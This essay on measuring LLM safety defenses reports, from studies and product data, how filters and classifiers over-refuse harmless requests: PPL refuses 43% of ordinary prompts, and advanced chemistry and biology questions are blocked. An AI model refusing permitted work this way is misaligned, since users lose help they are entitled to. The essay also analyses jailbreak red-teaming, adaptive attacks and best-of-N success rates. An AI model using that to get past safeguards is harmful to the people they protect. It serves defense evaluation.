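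Across the six models, PPL led to full refusals of 43% to 45% of ordinary prompts and 12% to 20% of safe XSTest prompts. The study concludes that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest, but this is true of Self-Defend on only five of the models and of PPL on none. XSTest's short, well-formed sentences probably trigger a filter for improbable text less often than the messier prompts real people write. A developer who tested PPL only on XSTest would underestimate how often it leads to refusals of ordinary prompts by more than half.

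These figures are also evidence against the study's suggestion that rule-based defenses such as PPL are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. The study favors them because they preserve accuracy and add little computation, but few companies would accept a filter that refuses 43% of ordinary prompts. PPL also blocked only one percentage point more of the unsafe prompts on Qwen2-7B, although these were plain requests, not the gibberish attacks it is designed to catch.

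Llama Guard's results are harder to interpret. It barely changed the refusal rates, but health accuracy fell from 49% to 15% and law accuracy from 31% to 10%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so 10% is about what guessing would give. The guard may have blocked the answers, or the added step may have put them in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Those problems need different fixes, and someone would have to read the responses to find out which occurred.

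Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. It describes XSTest as having 200 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, but its percentages fit the correct counts of 250 safe and 200 unsafe. Its percentages for Open Assistant suggest about 250 prompts instead of the stated 1,000. Partial refusals seem to include full refusals for four of the models but not for the other two. For one defense on Microsoft's Phi model, the full and partial rates add up to 111%. The comparisons above therefore use only full refusals. With 250 prompts, the margin of error on a rate of 43% is about six points, which is far too small to explain PPL's result.

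### Refusals caused by position and wording

Karne's retrained guards learned to judge some requests by their wording. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines defenses against prompt injection for similar shortcuts. In the training examples for these defenses, the malicious instruction often comes late in the prompt and contains typical phrases.

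One test of the effect of position put two unrelated harmless questions in one prompt and scored each answer separately. The questions below come from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. StruQ and SecAlign are methods of training a model to resist injected instructions.

| Model and defense | First question refused | Second question refused | Accuracy on second question |
|---|---|---|---|
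| Llama 3, no defense | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, no defense | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

XSTest would not reveal this problem, because each of its prompts contains one question. Ordinary traffic could, because many users often ask two things at once. Nothing in these prompts indicated that the second question came from an attacker, and a user who asked both would want both answers. Still, there is a case for the defended models' behavior, since StruQ and SecAlign are designed to stop a model from obeying extra instructions hidden in documents.

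Li and colleagues tested the effect of wording with 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. They compared five guard models' refusals of these prompts with those of about 4,000 other harmless texts. They also removed the words from the 113 prompts and ran them again.

| Guard | Other harmless texts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
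| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the trigger words, which raise refusals by 30 points for ProtectAIv2 and 11 for LakeraGuard. LakeraGuard still refused nearly half of the 113 prompts without the words, so most of its false positives on them must have another cause. Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points. That matches the difference between the first two columns for both defenses, but those columns cover different prompts.

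FMOPS and Deepset show a different problem. Removing the words made little difference to Deepset, but only because it refuses nearly everything in this set and about two-thirds of other harmless text. A paired test of wording can make such a guard look unbiased, so the results also need to include the guard's ordinary false positive rate.

### One classifier and four groups of harmless requests

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that the mix of harmless requests matters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues placed an input classifier and an output classifier around Claude 3.5 Sonnet to block help with chemical weapons, and measured the side effects on four groups of requests.

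| Requests | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | Added refusals | 0.38 points |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | Added refusals | 3.4 points |
| MMLU chemistry questions | False positive rate | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | False positive rate | 26.05% |

The classifiers blocked GPQA's graduate-level science questions about 17 times as often as the easier MMLU questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers weren't capable enough in chemistry to identify the GPQA questions as harmless. They offer some evidence for this: larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on both sets of questions than smaller ones that were equally robust to attacks.

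Neither specialist figure measures how often a working chemist's harmless requests would be refused. GPQA contains exam questions, whereas chemists mostly ask about their own experiments. The WildChat conversations are real, but a language model selected them by judging only whether each requested chemistry information, not whether it was harmless, so some of the 3.4% may have been correct refusals. The evidence firmly supports a large difference between groups, but not a precise rate for professionals.

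Weighting these groups, as with strata of harmful requests, gives an estimate of the overall rate on a different service. The next table uses rates of 3.4% for everyday chemistry, 26% for advanced chemistry and an assumed 0.35% for everything else. Each group's share of requests is hypothetical.

| Service | Everything else | Everyday chemistry | Advanced chemistry | Overall false positive rate |
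|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Tutor for a chemistry course | 40% | 55% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Assistant for a chemistry laboratory | 30% | 20% | 50% | 13.8% |

The classifier and its threshold are the same in each row. A laboratory that relied on the general assistant's figure would expect about four wrong refusals in 1,000 requests and get 138. Conversely, someone who quoted only the GPQA result would conclude that the classifier was unusable, although most users of a general assistant would rarely notice it.

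The way Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds helps explain the pattern. They chose the most sensitive setting at which the system raised the refusal rate by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, and refused at most 5% of single-turn WildChat requests. None of these limits covered advanced chemistry, so nothing in the procedure prevented a high false positive rate there.

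The paper's most prominent safety result also comes from a different system. In a red-teaming program, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a domain. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it did not go through the same program. The prototype's red-teaming result therefore doesn't establish how well the later version resists human attackers.

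Anthropic's announcement of the paper describes the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals as not statistically significant. The published error bars were calculated as if the refusal rates with and without classifiers came from separate samples. If both systems received the same 5,000 conversations, a paired comparison would be more appropriate. The classifiers can add refusals but can't remove any, so 19 extra refusals would be hard to attribute to chance unless the model's own answers varied between runs. The increase was probably real, but small for the average user.

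### Claude Fable 5 and its biology users

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests diverted, at first to Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. It said this was no longer enough because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and its models had become better at real scientific work.

In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into a patient's cells in gene therapy. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Models of its class did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

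Users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The blocking became a running joke. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These anecdotes show that the problem mattered to some users, but not how many harmless requests it affected.

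Independent testers provided better evidence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when the testing company Vals AI evaluated it. Vals AI scored the model in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
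|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index fell by only 0.2 points, while the science score fell by nearly 38. If both scores came from the same run, Fable 5 must have refused between 38% and 44% of the GPQA questions. The lower bound is the number of extra points the fallback earned, and the upper bound follows from Fable 5 answering 56% correctly itself. Anthropic's figure for all traffic, fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback, was compatible with much more frequent refusals for scientists.

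The score that describes a user's experience depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically as the fallback. After the same classifier decision, developers using the API received a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. The 93% score shows that the fallback was good enough for most of these exam questions, but it doesn't measure how much users lost on research tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

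The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. It mainly helped students, people with everyday health questions, and doctors and nurses doing clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. A student may therefore have seen nearly all fallbacks disappear while a virologist saw little change.

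Anthropic published no detection rate for either version, so the effect on missed harmful requests is unknown.

### What a fall in fallbacks can mean

A developer can reduce fallbacks by raising the threshold, narrowing the policy or building a classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately. Only the last improves the test, but all three can produce the same 85% fall. In every row of this hypothetical example with 100,000 biology requests, fallbacks drop from 90,000 to 13,500.

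| What changed | Restricted requests caught, before | Restricted requests caught, after | Harmless requests diverted, before | Harmless requests diverted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 4,950 of 5,000 | 3,000 of 5,000 | 85,050 of 95,000 | 10,500 of 95,000 |
| Better classifier | 4,950 of 5,000 | 4,950 of 5,000 | 85,050 of 95,000 | 8,550 of 95,000 |
| Narrower policy | 90,000 of 90,000 | 13,500 of 13,500 | 0 of 10,000 | 0 of 86,500 |

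Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity from 99% to 60%, while the better classifier keeps it at 99%. In the last row, the classifier makes no errors before or after the update. The developer has decided to allow 76,500 requests it used to restrict. Users would welcome this change as much as a better classifier, and it may well be the right decision, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

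Anthropic's description suggests that more than one of these changes happened. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, which changes the policy or at least states it more precisely. It then retrained the classifier, which it says became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving toward the dangerous end, which could represent any of the three changes. The account is plausible, but we can't tell from the 85% figure how much each change contributed.

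The changes can also work against each other. For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which should reduce interventions. Because the model was more capable, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, which should increase them. A count of interventions reflects only the net effect. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after the September 2026 update, and that figure also reflects only the net effect.

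Anthropic could separate the explanations by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests, labeled under both the old and new policies. If it adjusted the new classifier's threshold to match the old one's sensitivity, a lower false positive rate under the same labels would mean the new classifier better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues used this logic when they compared classifiers of different sizes at equal robustness. The requests whose labels differ between the policies would show how much of the fall came from the new rules.

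Such a test needs restricted requests as well as harmless ones. A company may not want to publish examples of dangerous biology, but it could still publish the counts, and an outside evaluator could check them without releasing the requests.

### How often studies of defenses report over-refusal

Beyer and colleagues first argued in March 2025 that studies of defenses do not consistently report the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Many studies tested whether the defended model kept its general abilities but didn't use an over-refusal test set such as XSTest. Testing general abilities isn't enough, because the PPL results show that accuracy on tasks can stay the same while refusals of ordinary prompts rise sharply. Beyer and colleagues recommend always measuring safety and over-refusal together. They note that testing over-refusal takes little compute, because each prompt needs only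 one response, while an attack can require thousands of computations per prompt.

The version published at a major machine-learning conference in 2026 repeats the criticism. It is only weak evidence about current practice, because the exceptions it cites all date from 2024 and it gives no count of the papers that report over-refusal. Settling the question would require a systematic review of recent defense papers.

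Recent examples suggest that the criticism still holds, though many evaluations now report results for both harmful and harmless requests. Karne and Cunningham and colleagues fixed the false positive rate before comparing detection, and Li and colleagues focused mainly on harmless requests. But OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra and Anthropic's biology update each covered only one type of request.

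Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 shows why readers need refusal rates for both malicious and legitimate requests. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

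## Attackers who adapt to the test

The most serious objection to evaluating refusal-based defenses like medical tests is that attackers can adapt, which implies that a defense has no fixed sensitivity to measure. Someone who gets a refusal from an AI system can reword the request, see what happens and try again, whereas a tumor doesn't change because a hospital buys a new scanner.

### The objection, premise by premise

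1. Evaluators estimate sensitivity from a set of harmful requests that they chose before the test.
2. The estimate applies to real use only if real harmful requests resemble that set.
3. Attackers can see which requests the system refuses, and they choose their next requests accordingly.
4. The harmful requests that a defense receives therefore depend on the defense itself, and they shift toward the kinds it misses.
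5. For some harms one success is enough, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding matters more than the share of attempts that fail.

If all five premises hold, sensitivity on a fixed test set is a poor guide to protection against a determined attacker. The first two also underlie spectrum bias, but the usual remedy of reweighting the test cases fails here, because an attacker can notice whether crude or subtle requests get through and send only that kind.

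The evidence for the third and fourth premises is strong. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that prompts in a fixed set don't change in response to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks tailored to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For one model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% with tailored attacks.

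These results show that attackers can defeat the defenses, but not how hard it is to do so. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and their automated attacks on detectors used the detector's confidence score, which ordinary users rarely see. They say they did not aim to measure how difficult an attack is.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the harm. One complete set of instructions for a weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe, while one abusive message does limited damage.

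### What repeated attempts do to a sensitivity of 99%

If a defense stops each attempt with probability Se, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − Seⁿ.

With a sensitivity of 99% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Sensitivity per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
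| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Cutting the miss rate by a factor of ten forces an attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This slows a person typing by hand, but does little to stop a program that sends thousands of requests.

Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% figure can be far too high or too low. In each row below, the defense stops 99% of first attempts on average.

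| How the chance of getting through varies | Requests that get through within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on every attempt | 63% |
| Half of the requests have a 2% chance and half have none | 43% |
| 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do | 1% |
| The chance is 1% for 20 attempts, then 5% as the attacker learns | 99% |

Differences between requests can only lower the figure, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that always fail or would have succeeded anyway. The figure rises if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Repeating an identical prompt adds nothing if the system always gives the same answer, so *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking how many of the responses to repeated attempts are distinct. An operator can also limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts. If it suspends an account at the tenth refusal,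 an attacker facing a sensitivity of 99% has about a 10% chance of getting through before the suspension, although the attacker may then open another account.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how attack success grows with repeated attempts on 159 harmful requests. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, 93% of the requests succeeded at least once within 1,000 attempts. Extrapolating from each request's success rate in its first 100 attempts predicted only 77%. The prediction was too low because it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000.

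Their alternative assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. The share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks roughly in proportion to

N^(−α),

where N is the number of attempts and a smaller α means that more requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.5, multiplying the attempts by 100 cuts the surviving share by a factor of ten. Under independence with one common chance, it would shrink exponentially. The model predicted 89% for the GPT-4.1-mini test, and across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge it reduced the average error from 12.0 points to 1.7. It still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns.

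Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of safe responses as harmful, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators should therefore have people check the reported successes in any test with many attempts.

### Requests, conversations and attackers

Whether 99% is a good result also depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose ten attackers each hold ten conversations of ten requests, and ten of the 1,000 requests get through.

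| Where the ten successes fall | Requests that succeed | Conversations with a success | Attackers with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| One for each attacker | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The rate per request helps estimate how much harmful material gets out. The rate per conversation suits defenses that act on a whole exchange, because an attacker can build up to a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. An evaluator who wants to know whether a determined person would succeed has to count attackers, so a thousand requests from ten people are a sample of ten.

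In public red-teaming contests, the success rate per attempt can differ widely from the share of participants who succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. The average participant made about 1,260 attempts, so if everyone had tried equally often with an independent 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded. Differences in skill are one likely reason so many did not. Uneven effort is another, since someone who made only ten attempts at that rate would have had a 25% chance of any success.

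Even the attacker can be too small a unit of analysis, because people share methods that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a system that an expert broke in ten minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. Once someone has published such a method, the average attacker's skill matters much less.

### How far the replies go

One reply is that the objection concerns only harmful requests. This is entirely right for the false positive rate, because people with harmless requests aren't trying to defeat the defense. Some rephrase or leave after a refusal, but they don't search for the defense's weak points. The over-refusal rate in a random sample of traffic therefore remains a good estimate until the traffic or the system changes.

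A labeled sample of recent traffic is only partly adequate for measuring sensitivity. Much misuse is probably casual, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Sensitivity on the sample measures that value. But the few attackers who could do the most damage might not appear in the sample, and casual users can adopt a skilled attacker's method as soon as it spreads.

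Another reply is that diagnostic methods already handle subjects who want to avoid detection. In doping control, a laboratory can measure how reliably its test detects a given amount of a known drug. That accuracy is well defined, but it isn't the share of doping athletes who get caught, because athletes choose which drugs to take and when. Anti-doping agencies respond by testing without notice and storing samples that they can reanalyze years later. Athletes also can't take an official test repeatedly and submit only a clean result.

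Fraud detection is a closer parallel, since a criminal learns immediately whether a bank has declined a payment. Banks keep updating their models, and customers later reveal many of the missed frauds by disputing payments. AI developers rarely get this feedback, because someone who obtains dangerous instructions has no reason to report it. These fields show that accuracy statistics remain useful against adversaries if evaluators repeat the measurements often, but they give no evidence that the sensitivity measured in one study will last.

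Diseases can also evade tests. In 2006, Swedish researchers reported a variant of chlamydia that lacked the piece of DNA two commercial tests detected, and it had spread while infected people tested negative. Attackers differ from diseases only in degree, but the difference is large because an attacker can deliberately try a new approach every few seconds, without waiting for natural selection to produce one by accident.

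### What Constitutional Classifiers++ measured

Evaluators can report high-risk vulnerabilities rather than a proportion, as the January 2026 study of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ shows. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They classed an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

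| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

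The last two systems are cascades. In the first, a small classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the second, the production system, a probe passes on about 5.5%, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45.

The available figures for how long attacks took to find cover different things. Participants found four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, and reported working an average of 27 hours on each. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production system took 30. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

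The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries is not one minus sensitivity. Treating it that way would give the production system a sensitivity of 99.9995%, which is meaningless because a participant may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, and that attack may then work on many further requests. The rate also falls if participants send more unproductive queries. Anthropic let participants query the two cascades without using up credits, which may have encouraged this.

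The trend in the table is encouraging but uncertain. The production system had one vulnerability discovered in 198,000 queries, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. That interval includes the previous generation's rate, at which the same number of queries would have had about a 12% chance of revealing no more than one vulnerability.

Cunningham and colleagues add their own caveats. The systems protected different Claude models, though they doubt this matters much. For the cascades, they changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria. They counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people using the program for other purposes. The most important caveat is that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks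 for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The program's failure to find any therefore reflected who was looking and what tools they had.

The team compared classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, about 7,000 exchanges in all, which is a sensible use of a diagnostic test. But they chose the best weights for combining classifiers on the same data they used to score the combinations, which slightly favors the combinations. They warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and they also recommend regular human red-teaming.

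The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the classifiers recorded decisions without acting on them. The rate includes correct refusals, but Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents it as a rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system's 2025 figure of 0.38%. Against the last-generation system in the table, the drop is 32%. The production system also refuses more traffic than the two versions before it, so some of its extra robustness may come from refusing more.

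### Measuring the cost of an attack

Ordinary attack success rates count a success on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per target by the success rate:

cost per success = average effort per target / attack success rate.

If attackers use an average of 50 queries per target against a defended model and succeed on 10% of targets, they need 500 queries per success. If they use four queries per target without the defense and succeed on 80%, they need five, so the defense increases the queries needed per success by a factor of 100. Comparing the success rates alone would show only an eightfold improvement.

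Attackers' effort can also be measured in expert time or money. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of biological misuse, one system was jailbroken in ten minutes, while another released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Even so, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the price of a reliable jailbreak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. No single unit captures every kind of effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses computing operations but acknowledges that they leave out practical limits such as memory and delay.

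All these figures can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so measuring protection in hours of human work may now overstate it. A new model version can also change the result. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attack success was 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1.

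The attacks that are discovered also vary in how serious they are. Two attacks on Anthropic's last-generation classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, so an attacker who used either would have received worse help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easily people can use them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

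### Which quantities need which design

A diagnostic design tests a defense on a defined sample of labeled requests and reports the results as proportions. A search-effort design gives capable people or programs a goal and a budget, lets them adapt, and records what they find and how much effort it takes.

| Quantity | Design | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Diagnostic | Harmless requests from ordinary and specialist users |
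| Precision of refusals | Diagnostic | A random sample of refused requests |
| Sensitivity to casual misuse | Diagnostic | Harmful requests in recent traffic, including unflagged ones |
| Improvement from one classifier to the next | Diagnostic for known attacks, search effort for new ones | The same requests for both, then separate searches with equal budgets |
| Difficulty of defeating the defense | Search effort | Hours, queries or money per discovery, for a stated kind of attacker |
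| Damage from one discovery | Search effort | Questions answered, and in how much detail |

A search that finds nothing still puts an upper limit on the rate of discoveries. If testers spend 1,700 hours without a discovery, the rule of three (an upper bound of about 3 / *n*) suggests that discoveries occur at most about once every 570 hours. This bound applies only to testers with similar skills and tools, and only while the system stays the same.

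Both designs should test the same version at the same threshold, because a system could survive any search by refusing everything.

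## What clinical reporting standards require

Readers can't tell whether two figures describe the same system at the same threshold unless the evaluators disclose both. Medicine handles this with reporting standards such as STARD, which list what a study report must include, and appraisal tools such as QUADAS, which give reviewers a structured way to judge whether they can trust a result.

A study's reporting and its methods can differ in quality. Suppose a team tests a defense on 50 crude prompts, lets the defense's own guard model label them, and states all this openly. The study is well reported, but nobody should rely on its result. Another team might run an excellent study but forget to describe how it chose its prompts. Reviewers would then have to rate the sampling as unclear, however good it was.

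### From STARD to STARD-AI

STARD began in 2003 as a list of 25 items. Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues (2016) described its first revision, STARD 2015, in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*. By then, more than 200 biomedical journals had adopted STARD. The revision has 30 items, and the additions include the study's hypotheses, intended sample size, registration and protocol. Bossuyt and colleagues added hypotheses because authors who never stated one can more easily interpret their results generously.

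The 2015 list did not suit AI-based tests. In *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) pointed to unclear data preparation, inconsistent use of the word "validation", and unfamiliar measures such as the F-score. They surveyed 80 experts and held a focus group with patients and members of the public. They then planned several rounds of voting, in which an item would pass if at least 75% of the panel rated it important.

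Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the result, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in September 2025. They report that more than 240 people took part in the process. STARD-AI has 40 numbered items. Counting lettered parts separately, 14 are new and 4 are revised versions of older ones. Most of the new items concern the dataset, how the developers built the test, errors and fairness across groups, and access to data, code and stored outputs.

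Authors fill in a form stating where in the article they address each item. One copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a study based on acoustic features, has nine blank entries, including those for sample size, error analysis, and availability of data and code. The article may still contain this information, but an editor can see from the blanks which items to check.

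Evaluators of language models have begun to borrow these items. Afrasyab found that no single guideline covered a computational test of clinical models, so the study's checklist combines principles from STARD-AI and several other guidelines. The checklist gives a reason for each item marked "not applicable".

### The items that matter most for a defense

**Intended use (items 3, 15d and 34).** Authors must state what the test is for and how it fits into a workflow. For example, STARD distinguishes a triage test, which decides who gets further testing, from a replacement for an existing test. More false positives are acceptable from a guard model used for triage than from one that refuses requests by itself. STARD-AI also requires authors to name the test's users and the expertise they need.

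**Eligibility and sampling (items 7 to 11 and 28).** These items require authors to list the inclusion and exclusion criteria in the order they applied them, first for participants and then for data. Authors must also give the setting and dates, and state whether the participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. Prompts taken from a public benchmark are a convenience series because evaluators use them mainly for their availability. Item 28 requires authors to state whether the dataset has the distribution of the target condition they would expect in real use. A test set in which half the prompts are harmful does not match that distribution.

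**Index test version and threshold (items 13 and 15a to 15c).** Authors must describe the test in enough detail for others to replicate it, including the software version and the sizes of the training, validation and test sets. They must also explain each threshold and disclose whether they chose it in advance. A threshold chosen after seeing the results partly fits chance features of that sample, so it will usually perform worse on a new one.

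**Reference standard (items 12 and 16a to 16c).** Authors must describe how they established who had the condition, why they chose that method, and what counted as a positive result. STARD-AI also requires them to report who labeled the data and how experienced the labelers were, so mentioning only "expert labels" would not satisfy these items.

**Blinding (items 17a and 17b).** Authors must report whether the people who read the index test knew the reference results, and whether the people who assigned the reference results knew the index test results. The second is more likely to be a problem when evaluating a refusal-based defense. A labeler who sees that a model refused a borderline request may be more inclined to call the request harmful, which makes the refusal look correct.

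**Indeterminate and missing results (items 19 and 20).** Authors must explain how they handled results that were neither positive nor negative and results they never obtained. Judges produce such results too. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a judge sorted 4,065 refusals by type and returned nothing for 4% of them. The analysis counted these as "other", although a manual review suggested that most responses in that category were safety refusals. The paper discloses this, so readers can see that its count of safety refusals is probably too low.

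**Participant flow (item 24).** A diagram shows how many participants entered the study, how many dropped out at each stage, and why. Suppose evaluators collect 1,000 harmful prompts, discard 100 because labelers disagreed about them, and lose another 100 to software errors. If the defense stops 760 of the remaining 800, its sensitivity is 95%. If all 100 prompts lost to errors would have got past the defense, its sensitivity is 760 / 900, or 84%. A reader can't calculate the second figure if the paper reports only "n = 800".

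**Cross-tabulation (item 30).** Authors publish the counts of index test results against the reference standard, so that readers can calculate whatever measure they need. A combined score doesn't allow this. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) scores models on XSTest with one "wrong rate":

wrong rate = (250 / 450) × (share of safe prompts refused) + (200 / 450) × (share of unsafe prompts fully answered).

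On XSTest, a defense that refuses 36% of safe prompts and answers no unsafe ones has the same wrong rate, 20%, as one that refuses no safe prompts and answers 45% of unsafe ones. The wrong rate also weights the two kinds of error by a prevalence of 44%, only because 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe.

### How reviewers use QUADAS-3

Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, published the current appraisal tool in February 2026. It replaces QUADAS-2, which dates from 2011. Its main users are authors of systematic reviews, who have to decide how far to trust each study they include. They work through six phases:

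1. State the question that the review will answer.
2. Define the ideal test accuracy trial for that question.
3. Draw a flow diagram of the study.
4. Choose which of the study's accuracy estimates to assess.
5. Assess each estimate for risk of bias and for applicability.
6. Make an overall judgment of each estimate.

According to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, reviewers complete the first two phases once per review, the next two once per study, and the last two once for each estimate they selected.

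The ideal test accuracy trial is the hypothetical study that reviewers would want if there were no practical constraints. Reviewers compare each real study with this ideal, asking how the study differs from it and whether the difference could change the result.

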